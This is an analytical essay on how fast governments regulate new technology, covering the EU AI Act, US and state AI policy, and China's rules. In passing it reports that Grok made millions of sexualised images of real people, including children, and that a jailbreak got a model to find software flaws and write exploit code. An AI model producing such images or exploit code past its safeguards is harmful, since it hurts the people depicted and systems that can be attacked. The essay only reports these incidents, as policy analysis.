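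In the early 1970s, only a few laboratories could work with recombinant DNA, and their scientists wanted rules, even though there had been no disaster and the state had no monopoly on the technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts that the scientists imposed a voluntary moratorium and met in 1975 at Asilomar, in California, to assess the risks and agree on levels of containment. Their agreement became the basis of the official guidelines issued in July 1976 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. The NIH could issue these without waiting for Congress, but they bound only institutions that took its money, and private companies followed them by choice. Under a stricter definition of a rule, regulation took much longer in this case.

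Visible disasters can greatly speed up regulation. In 1968 an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and Congress passed a new mine safety law the following year. According to Yackee and Yackee, the federal Bureau of Mines had usually proposed three or four rules a year, but it proposed 11 in 1970 and 21 in 1971. By then cars were killing more than 50,000 Americans a year, but there had been no federal car safety law until 1966. Road deaths came one or two at a time, and people tended to blame the driver. Regulation seems to depend less on the number of deaths than on whether they happen all at once and have an obvious culprit.

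Industry consent helps too, but it doesn't guarantee speed. Leaders of the young American aviation industry asked for federal regulation because they believed aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential until the public thought them safe. They still had to wait until 1926, because opponents distrusted the federal government or wanted to leave the matter to the states. DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-depleting CFCs, didn't support international limits on them until 1986, the year before the Montreal Protocol. Its support may have made the treaty possible, or DuPont may have seen that limits were coming and hoped to sell the substitutes.

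Five cases are too few to distinguish between four explanations, especially since the quickest cases had several advantages at once. Frontier AI has one of those advantages, because only a few companies build the most capable models. But these companies are private, as the car makers were, and they disagree about what regulation they want.

### Choosing the dates, and choosing the cases

How long regulation takes depends largely on the starting point. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash". On 10 June, the SEC published new rules for pausing trade in individual shares. *Regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes*, a forum post that collects such cases, quotes a 2010 article by Serritella that called the SEC "quick to react". The post itself calls the SEC slow and finds that its early rule changes did little about high-frequency trading,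 in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. The lag was five weeks measured from the crash, but twelve years measured from 1998, when the post says high-frequency trading began. Pierce's example of fast rule-making also depends on the starting point. A law of 1852 set up a board to make steamboats safer, and within five years the board had taken all the steps needed to cut the number of boiler explosions. But by 1852, commercial steamboats had been running in America for 45 years.

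The end date is just as flexible. American states began setting speed limits for cars in 1901, only 15 years after Benz's invention. Britain regulated aviation in 1920, six years before the United States. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) recounts that an act of 1958 created the Federal Aviation Administration. Someone who thinks aviation safety needed a strong central regulator might choose that date, which would stretch the American interval from 23 years to 55. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, only four years after the chemists' warning, but the Montreal Protocol did not take effect until 1989.

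The best starting date for measuring a delay in regulation depends on what the measurement is for. For 46 years after the invention of CFCs, nobody knew that they could damage the ozone layer. That delay reflects the Collingridge dilemma, the difficulty of foreseeing a technology's harms while it is still easy to control, rather than slow lawmaking. Governments might have shortened the 13 years between the discovery of the risk in 1974 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. For cars, the choice of starting date matters little, because people knew almost from the start that cars could kill.

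Famous cases also make a biased sample, because writers remember the technologies whose regulation involved a scandal, a disaster or a long fight. Hardly anyone cites the rules on private space flight, which an agency finished before the industry had customers. Counting from the first *major* rule also makes the delay look longer, since it ignores smaller, earlier measures. Technologies that still have no major rule are left out because they have no interval to measure, which makes the typical delay look shorter.

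The same problem affects the debate about agencies. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* argues that people rely on anecdotes about slow rules, such as a worker safety rule that spent three years in White House review, while broader data show little sign of a government-wide problem. The steamboat board is also an anecdote, though a more favorable one. A fair test would choose technologies without regard to how governments treated them, then follow each one. The notes on regulatory lags found that few researchers had compiled even the basic intervals, and that most research concerned industries that were already heavily regulated, such as insurance.

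### Is the lag growing?

Apart from CFCs, the intervals fall steadily by date of invention, from 80 years for cars to four for recombinant DNA. This is not evidence that governments are getting faster, because recent technologies can appear on the list only if governments regulated them fairly quickly. A technology invented in 1972 that took 80 years to regulate could not be included until 2052.

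Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* argues instead that older technologies spread slowly enough to give regulators "ample time", while today's do not. It gives no figures on how regulators used that time, and the history of the car does not suggest they used it well. Cars spread over decades, yet Congress did not pass a major car safety law until 1966. Slow adoption gives governments the chance to act early, but it may also remove the urgency to do so.

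The better data suggest that institutions have slowed modestly at most. The final stage of rule-making at the Interior Department lengthened after 1975, and European laws may now take a couple of months longer than they did a decade ago. Both changes are far smaller than the growth in AI capabilities. GAO's average comes from a single period, so it can't show a trend. *Accountability in AI* (2021) found that the EU went from widespread discussion of principles to a draft law about twice as fast for AI as for data protection. This is some evidence against a growing lag, but it covers only the time taken to reach a proposal, which is much easier to produce than an enforced rule.

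Lag is therefore common, but there is little sign that it is getting much longer in years. The gap could still widen if the technology speeds up. Suppose an agency takes four years to make a rule, as in GAO's sample. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, it will double about seven times in those four years. At the more recent rate of about four months, it will double twelve times. Even if the agency were no slower than before, the models on the market when it finished would be much further from the ones it studied at the start.

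## What does the EU AI Act's timetable show?

The EU's AI Act is a useful test of whether AI is outpacing the law, because nearly every stage of it has a public date. The Act sorts AI mostly by use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants or running critical infrastructure, but the companies that provide these systems must manage the risks, keep logs, let people oversee the system and make it suitably accurate. Most other uses face light duties or none.

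### Overtaken while still a draft

The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, which works well for a tool built to rank CVs but less well for a model that can also write software and give medical advice. It had no separate rules for such general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, on 30 November 2022.

The member governments had already started to notice the gap, and within a week of ChatGPT's release they agreed on a joint position that mentioned general-purpose AI but left the Commission to settle the details later. The European Parliament added fuller duties for the underlying models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules for these models, and negotiators did not reach a political agreement until December 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

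The technology had overtaken the draft, but the slow procedure also gave legislators time to respond. If the AI Act had taken 20 months, the average for EU laws at the time, the Parliament and the Council would have signed it around 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out. It would probably have included little more on general-purpose models than the governments' outline.

Most of the duties did not start when the Act entered into force. The Act staggers them, and an amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several of the dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current ones:

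| Date | What starts to apply | Date in the original Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; duty to promote AI literacy among staff | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for countries to name their authorities | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; start of enforcement | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material | None (new rule) |
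| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of output from generative AI already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Every country must have a "sandbox", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

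Enforcement of the EU AI Act lags well behind its rules. It started in August 2026, 18 months after the first bans took effect and a year after the duties for general-purpose models did. Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began 44 months after ChatGPT's release.

The main high-risk duties will apply six years and seven months after the Commission proposed them, and some systems will still be exempt. The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026), exempts any high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date until its design changes significantly. If a single unit is sold in time, later copies of the same model are also exempt. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline, though those that keep redesigning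 their products, as many AI companies do, will benefit less.

### How missing standards held up the law

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. It postponed those duties mainly because, according to its preamble, many countries had not set up their authorities in time and the technical standards were late.

The standards matter because the Act itself is vague. It requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", for example, but doesn't say how many mistakes a CV-ranking tool may make or how anyone should count them. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual division of labour: the law defines what is acceptable, and technical standards specify how a company demonstrates it. In the EU, the most useful kind is a harmonised standard, which gives companies that follow it a presumption of compliance. It comes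 about in four steps:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for standards on particular subjects.
2. A committee of experts from companies, universities and civil-society groups drafts each standard.
3. National members and other interested parties comment on the draft, in a stage called the enquiry. The members then normally hold a formal vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

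Companies get the presumption only after the fourth step, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Until then, a regulator who doubts a product can ask the company to justify every choice it made.

Following the standards is voluntary, so the high-risk duties could legally have applied in August 2026 without them. Each company would then have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" meant, without knowing whether 27 national authorities would agree. The EU judged that keeping the original date was not worth the extra cost and the risk of uneven application.

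In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025. In September 2024 they reported "significant delays", according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). That decision set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. It came nine months after the warning and almost eight weeks after the old deadline, and it left ten weeks to finish. It also gave the standards bodies two months to submit an updated work plan, so the plan could arrive only a week before the standards were due.

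They missed that deadline too. In October 2025 the two bodies took what they called exceptional measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well at the enquiry, the members would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next edition. The new target was the last quarter of 2026. Under this faster process, a flaw that someone spots during the enquiry may remain in the published standard.

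The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It sets out how providers of high-risk AI should organise their quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a reference to it. The standard therefore took effect nearly 41 months after the original request, slightly longer than the Act took from proposal to entry into force. EN 18286 covers one of the ten subjects the Commission listed. The draft on risk management, another of the ten, reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

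Adam Leon Smith's *What happened* attributes the slow progress on standards to a tight timetable, scarce resources, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements in the Act that no existing international work covered. It also didn't help that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, while the co-legislators were still rewriting the law, and later had to revise the request to match the final text.

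The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was easier to start applying because companies could use ISO 27001, an international information security standard that was over a decade old when the EU adopted the law in 2016. Wasi and colleagues credit such standards with turning the GDPR into practical procedures, but doubt that the same arrangement can simply be copied for AI. ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages its information, while a standard for AI must also cover how a product behaves, and the same model may behave differently on data unlike anything in its tests. EN 18286 is closer to ISO 27001 because it covers a company's procedures. The standards on accuracy and robustness will probably be harder to write.

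The Commission's original Omnibus proposal would have started the high-risk duties once standards or other guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that members of the Parliament wanted those two dates fixed instead, for predictability. The final law fixes them. Companies now know when to be ready, but the duties can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

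### Five years for a standard, nine months for a code

Standards are slow to develop outside Europe too. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards for use worldwide, including one on managing the risks of AI. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, estimated that standard's development time at four to five years and called that far too long, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). This is one person's estimate, and his organization's members would be affected by the standard, but the European experience makes it easy to believe.

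The code of practice for general-purpose models took far less time. The Act called for it to explain how developers could meet their new duties on transparency, copyright and serious risks. Work began on 30 September 2024, with independent experts as chairs and nearly 1,000 participants. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, just over nine months later. That was ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May, but three weeks before the duties applied.

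A developer can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties, but the code is a weaker instrument than a harmonised standard. The European Union describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. The procedure was also less demanding, because the chairs could settle the wording after hearing objections, whereas a standards committee has to look for consensus. The chairs were writing for a few dozen companies at most, while the high-risk standards must suit everyone from hospital suppliers to recruitment firms. The code is therefore good evidence that the EU can produce detailed guidance on AI in under a year, but weaker evidence that it could have produced the high-risk standards as quickly.

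### Counting the doublings

METR's time horizon gives a rough estimate of how much AI can change over these periods. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{m/d}$ over $m$ months.

The Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. METR's original estimate of the doubling time, seven months, suits that period best:

$$\frac{39}{7}\approx 5.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{5.6}\approx 48$$

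So the horizon would have grown roughly 50-fold while the EU was making the law. The Omnibus then postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses by 16 months. At the latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling:

$$\frac{16}{3.6}\approx 4.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{4.4}\approx 21$$

On these figures, the horizon would double almost as many times during the postponement alone as during the whole legislative procedure. This comparison depends heavily on the recent pace continuing. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the horizon would grow about fivefold during the postponement instead of 21-fold.

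The calculation illustrates relative speed on software tasks, not risk. A program that ranks job applicants doesn't become 21 times as dangerous just because AI agents can work on longer programming tasks. Many high-risk systems, such as those that score loan applications, don't use a frontier model.

The postponement also did not affect the duties for general-purpose models, the part of the Act most exposed to fast progress. Those duties applied on schedule in August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force. The postponed duties concern particular uses, such as hiring, education and border control, where the main worries include bias and error. People wrongly refused a job or a school place before December 2027 will have less protection than the EU had planned. The delay does harm in such cases, but it would do so even if AI had stopped improving in 2024.

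### A number that technology can overtake

Technical progress is a more direct problem for the Act's computation threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer of such a model must test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

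Legislators chose computation because it is easy to count and developers can estimate it before training starts. It also tracked capability fairly well in 2023, when few models had crossed the line. But the link between the two loosens as methods improve. Suppose, purely for illustration, that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After three years, a developer could match a model that had once needed $10^{25}$ operations with

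$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^3}\approx 3.7\times 10^{23}$$

operations, far below the threshold. Meanwhile, ordinary developers with growing budgets would cross it with models that were no longer remarkable. The same number would then catch some models that pose little danger and miss others that pose more.

The Act's threshold counts the computation used for fine-tuning and other work to improve a model before release, which would include the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent progress. It doesn't count the computation used to produce each answer.

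The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold, or add other measures, as hardware and methods improve. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it writes under powers the legislators have given it. Under the procedure in the Omnibus, a delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period to six. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI agents' time horizon would double once or twice during the objection period. The Commission also needs time to draft the change and consult experts, but this is still much faster than passing a new law.

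The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, without changing the threshold, if the model is as capable as those above it or reaches very many users. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The threshold is therefore a starting presumption, and an outdated one does less harm than it would if the law relied on it entirely. However, this safeguard works only if someone at the Commission notices a risky model below the threshold.

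### Eight months for the Omnibus, eleven for a new ban

The Digital Omnibus is evidence that the EU can legislate quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it was in force just over eight months later. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* records a failed round of negotiations in late April and a nine-hour session before the deal of 7 May. In June the Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

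The 2 August date helped produce a deal, because without one the high-risk duties would have applied with almost no standards in place. Postponing duties is also easier to agree on than imposing them. The Omnibus would therefore be little evidence of the EU's ability to respond to new dangers if it did not also contain a new ban.

Nudification apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its AI assistant, Grok, for sexual images of real people on a huge scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. From this it estimated that Grok had made 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.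 A sample of that size makes the 3 million estimate precise, if one accepts the reviewers' definition of "sexualised". The figure for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

The first responses did not need a new law. X restricted the feature on 14 January, though Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people in images. On 26 January the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's existing law on online platforms (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

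The Omnibus did not include a ban when the Commission proposed it, almost six weeks before the sampled images began. MEPs called for one in March. The final text prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, along with systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the flood of images started. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

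Eleven months is fast for binding law. The ban may also stay useful for longer than the computation threshold. It covers AI systems intended to make such material, and those that can foreseeably be made to do so and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. What counts as adequate depends on the state of the art, so the standard rises as safeguards improve, without the need to amend a number in the law.

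However, it does not cover everything that caused the outcry. It excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so a picture that puts a stranger in a bikini is probably still legal under the AI Act, though it may break other laws. An unknown share of the 3 million images would have been of that kind.

The timing was partly luck, because an amending law happened to be before the Parliament with a deadline that everyone wanted to meet. If the scandal had broken a year later, the ban would probably have needed its own proposal. The eleven months are also counted from the Grok scandal, and the technology is older than that. An app called DeepNude was generating fake nude images from photographs of women in 2019, two years before the Commission drew up its first list of banned practices, which left such apps out. Counted from DeepNude, the EU took more than seven years.

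Enforcement is also incomplete. In late November 2026, 81 MEPs complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on the law that would give its regulator enforcement powers, 16 months after the deadline for naming an authority. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reported that the Commission's guidelines were also still a draft when the ban took effect, with a consultation open until 8 January 2027. The EU wrote this rule quickly, and the remaining delay comes from the national governments that have to apply it.

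### Too slow, or too early?

The high-risk delay can be read in two opposite ways. One is that the EU was too slow. It saw the dangers of automated hiring and policing in 2021, but the main duties will apply more than six years later. On this reading, the remedy would be to start work on standards sooner, pay more people to write them, and use substitutes when they are late. The Act already lets the Commission write substitutes, called common specifications, if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but the Omnibus lists these among the things that were not ready.

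On the other reading, the EU legislated too early. It imposed duties before anyone knew how a company could prove that it met them, and then had to retreat. Bengio and colleagues describe this risk of acting early as part of an evidence dilemma. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission called the subject "technically complex and novel". A later law could have built on mature standards, as the GDPR did. But experts would have had less reason to write those standards without a law that needed them, so waiting might only have postponed the same delay.

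Politicians who voted for the postponement gave different reasons for it. Arba Kokalari, who steered the Omnibus through the Parliament with Michael McNamara, described it as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and cutting red tape. McNamara said that the aim was legal certainty and that the Act's structure remained intact. For Kokalari, at least, the delay was partly a choice about how much regulation Europe should have, not only a response to late standards.

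Comparing the standards partly tests whether missing science caused the delays. If it did, standards on familiar subjects should have arrived on time and those on novel subjects late. Quality management is a familiar subject, and the international standard ISO 9001 has covered it since 1987. Yet EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, arrived more than a year after its original deadline. That points to slow procedures and too few people. The "too early" reading is more plausible for accuracy and robustness, because a committee has to decide how to test systems whose behaviour researchers still cannot reliably predict, and more staff would help with that only up to a point.

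## How quickly have the United States, China and Britain acted?

The United States, China and Britain have not regulated AI through one long statute, as the EU has. American presidents have issued executive orders and states have passed laws, but Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. China's internet regulator issues short binding rules for one kind of AI at a time. Britain relies on its existing regulators and on voluntary testing of frontier models.

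Congress can legislate on AI when the subject is narrow. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. Senators introduced the first version in June 2024, 23 months before the removal requirement took effect. No similar federal law covers frontier models, although Congress is considering bills.

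### An order that lasted 448 days

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote, which makes it quick, but it can impose duties on companies only where a statute already gives the president that power.

President Biden signed an order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. According to the law firm Linklaters, the order imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers. It relied on a 1950 statute about industrial production for national defence to cover the most powerful models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The department had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

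The order had lasted 448 days. Some of its aims survived because they did not depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately agreed to let government scientists test their major new models before and after release, and Anthropic kept doing so under Trump. In June 2026, Trump issued his own order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that several tasks in it resemble those in the order he had repealed 16 months earlier.

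### From Mythos to a secret framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House had an order almost ready by 21 May, when Trump pulled it over worries that it would handicap American companies against Chinese ones. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), that draft reportedly asked developers to share their models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump signed a softer version with a 30-day limit on 2 June.

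The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with three main parts:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how strong a model's hacking abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". It uses classified tests.
- Developers can volunteer a covered model for government testing, for up to 30 days before they give it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
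- Developers and officials choose those partners together.

The 30-day period therefore falls before the first outside users get the model, which may be well before its public release. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

The agencies met their deadline. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August that officials had finished the framework but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the two sides agreed on which records the government would look for, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 it found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them from the government's index,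 including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

The framework was finished less than four months after the Mythos announcement, which is very fast. At METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, AI agents' time horizon would have doubled about once in that time, compared with five or six times while the EU was making its AI Act. But this comparison makes the framework look more impressive than it is, because the framework is voluntary and did not require a published draft, responses to objections or a vote.

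### Three days in June

The administration moved far faster when it used a power it already had. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work, and Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and went on general sale.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's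 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. That act lets officials "inform" a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had never used one so broadly, to bar all foreigners everywhere from a product that had not been under export controls.

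The government could act this quickly because it used a private letter to one company, which needs no published draft or public comments. The federal rules in GAO's sample took four years on average.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's action to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to at least eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. All of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the government took away a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, while the ability that worried it remained available in other models.

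Anthropic is an interested party, and the government has not published its side. There is also a reasonable case for acting first, because officials faced the evidence dilemma over a matter of days. Those who believed that the jailbreak might unlock Mythos-level hacking could not have known within three days that it did not, and a careful hearing would have left the model online in the meantime.

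On 26 June the Commerce Department wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported, and more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

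Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that the market for frontier models was back where it had been before the government stepped in. The same users could use the same models again, but Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and a share of its computing power. These commitments may matter more than the 19 days of lost access.

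### Why critics call it licensing

A licensing system requires people to get an authority's permission before doing a certain thing. The June order disclaims any such system for AI, but in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal and security site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system".

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had made the argument at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step creates a licence, but argues that together they let the administration decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. A company that declines to take part in the "voluntary" process now knows that the Commerce Department can shut its product down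 overnight.

Conner's best evidence is OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July the press reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. No known law obliged OpenAI to wait those 12 days. It is reasonable to infer, though not established, that OpenAI waited because it feared export controls.

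The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached the same view. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". An early analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, concluded instead that the administration had little appetite to regulate AI. That was a fair reading of the order's text, but it did not anticipate how the government would use its other powers.

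The withheld records support Conner on one point. Twenty-eight of the 30 are messages to AI companies naming the partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The first is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, and the last 17 September. So officials were approving early users before they had finished writing the process for approving them, and they continued to do so after the summer's crisis had passed.

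The evidence that the government controls release to the *public* is weaker, since it consists mainly of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The arrangement also falls slightly short of licensing. An applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria, expect a decision by some date and appeal against a refusal, but Conner's Lawfare article notes that outsiders don't know which models this framework covers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

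A separate essay in Just Security argues that courts would quickly strike down a permit system with no statute behind it. So far the government has not had to defend one in court, because Anthropic complied with the letter on the day it arrived and OpenAI agreed to a request.

### The states

State legislatures considered more than 1,000 bills on AI in 2025. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted around 100 measures that year, roughly one in ten of those proposed. Most deal with deepfakes, chatbots or the use of AI by state agencies, not with frontier models.

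Three of the laws do cover frontier developers. The first was California's SB 53, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced on 7 January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, less than twelve months after its introduction. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed exactly a year before signing SB 53. Counted from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024, California took almost two years.

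New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after six months of negotiation over changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature took about three of the 22 months from introduction to effect, while more than half of the 22 months are a waiting period after signature, meant to let companies and officials prepare.

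The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirement for independent audits starts in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. California could pass the law quickly partly because it had dropped the more contested parts of SB 1047. The law requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't let any official hold back a model, so federal officials had to look elsewhere for that power when they decided that a model should come off the market.

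### China's four months

ChatGPT was never officially available in China, but Chinese companies rushed to build their own versions. On 11 April 2023, less than a month after Baidu unveiled its chatbot, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft measures on generative AI. The final version took effect on 15 August, 126 days after the draft and eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release.

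Three things made this possible. The measures are departmental rules, which the CAC and six other agencies could issue without a vote in the legislature. They are based on existing laws on cybersecurity and personal data. And the CAC was mostly extending a system it had built for earlier rules, whereas the EU was designing a new one. Since 2022, companies had had to file details of their influential recommendation algorithms with the regulator, and rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated media, had taken effect in January 2023.

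The public had one month to comment, until 10 May. That isn't short by international standards, since American agencies often allow 30 to 60 days. The two countries differ more in what agencies must do with the comments. An American agency that ignores a serious objection may lose in court, but the CAC did not have to explain how it had weighed the comments.

The final text was much milder than the draft, which had required generated content to be "true and accurate", a standard that no chatbot could have met. In the final measures, the agencies instead asked providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. They also dropped a duty to retrain a model within three months of discovering that it had produced banned content, and exempted systems that companies develop or use without offering them to the public in mainland China.

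The measures left providers with less legal certainty. They require a security assessment for services able to shape public opinion or mobilise society, which could describe almost any popular chatbot, but do not explain how to pass it. They also require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A national standards committee published detailed criteria only in February 2024, six months after the rules took effect. Under these criteria, for example, a company should check a sample of at least 4,000 items of its training data by hand and test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions.

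The EU had the same problem with its duties for high-risk AI systems and postponed them. China applied its measures and let officials decide case by case. Baidu opened its chatbot to the public at the end of August 2023, after receiving approval, and by the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 generative AI services. The approval system worked, but in its first months companies had to ask the regulator what it wanted.

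China took more time over its later rules on labelling. The CAC published a draft on 14 September 2024 and issued the final version with three other agencies in March 2025. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. The rules took almost a year to go from draft to taking effect, nearly three times as long as the measures on generative AI. But a mandatory technical standard took effect on the same day, so companies knew what a valid label looked like. The labelling rules still took effect eleven months before the EU's transparency rules began to apply.

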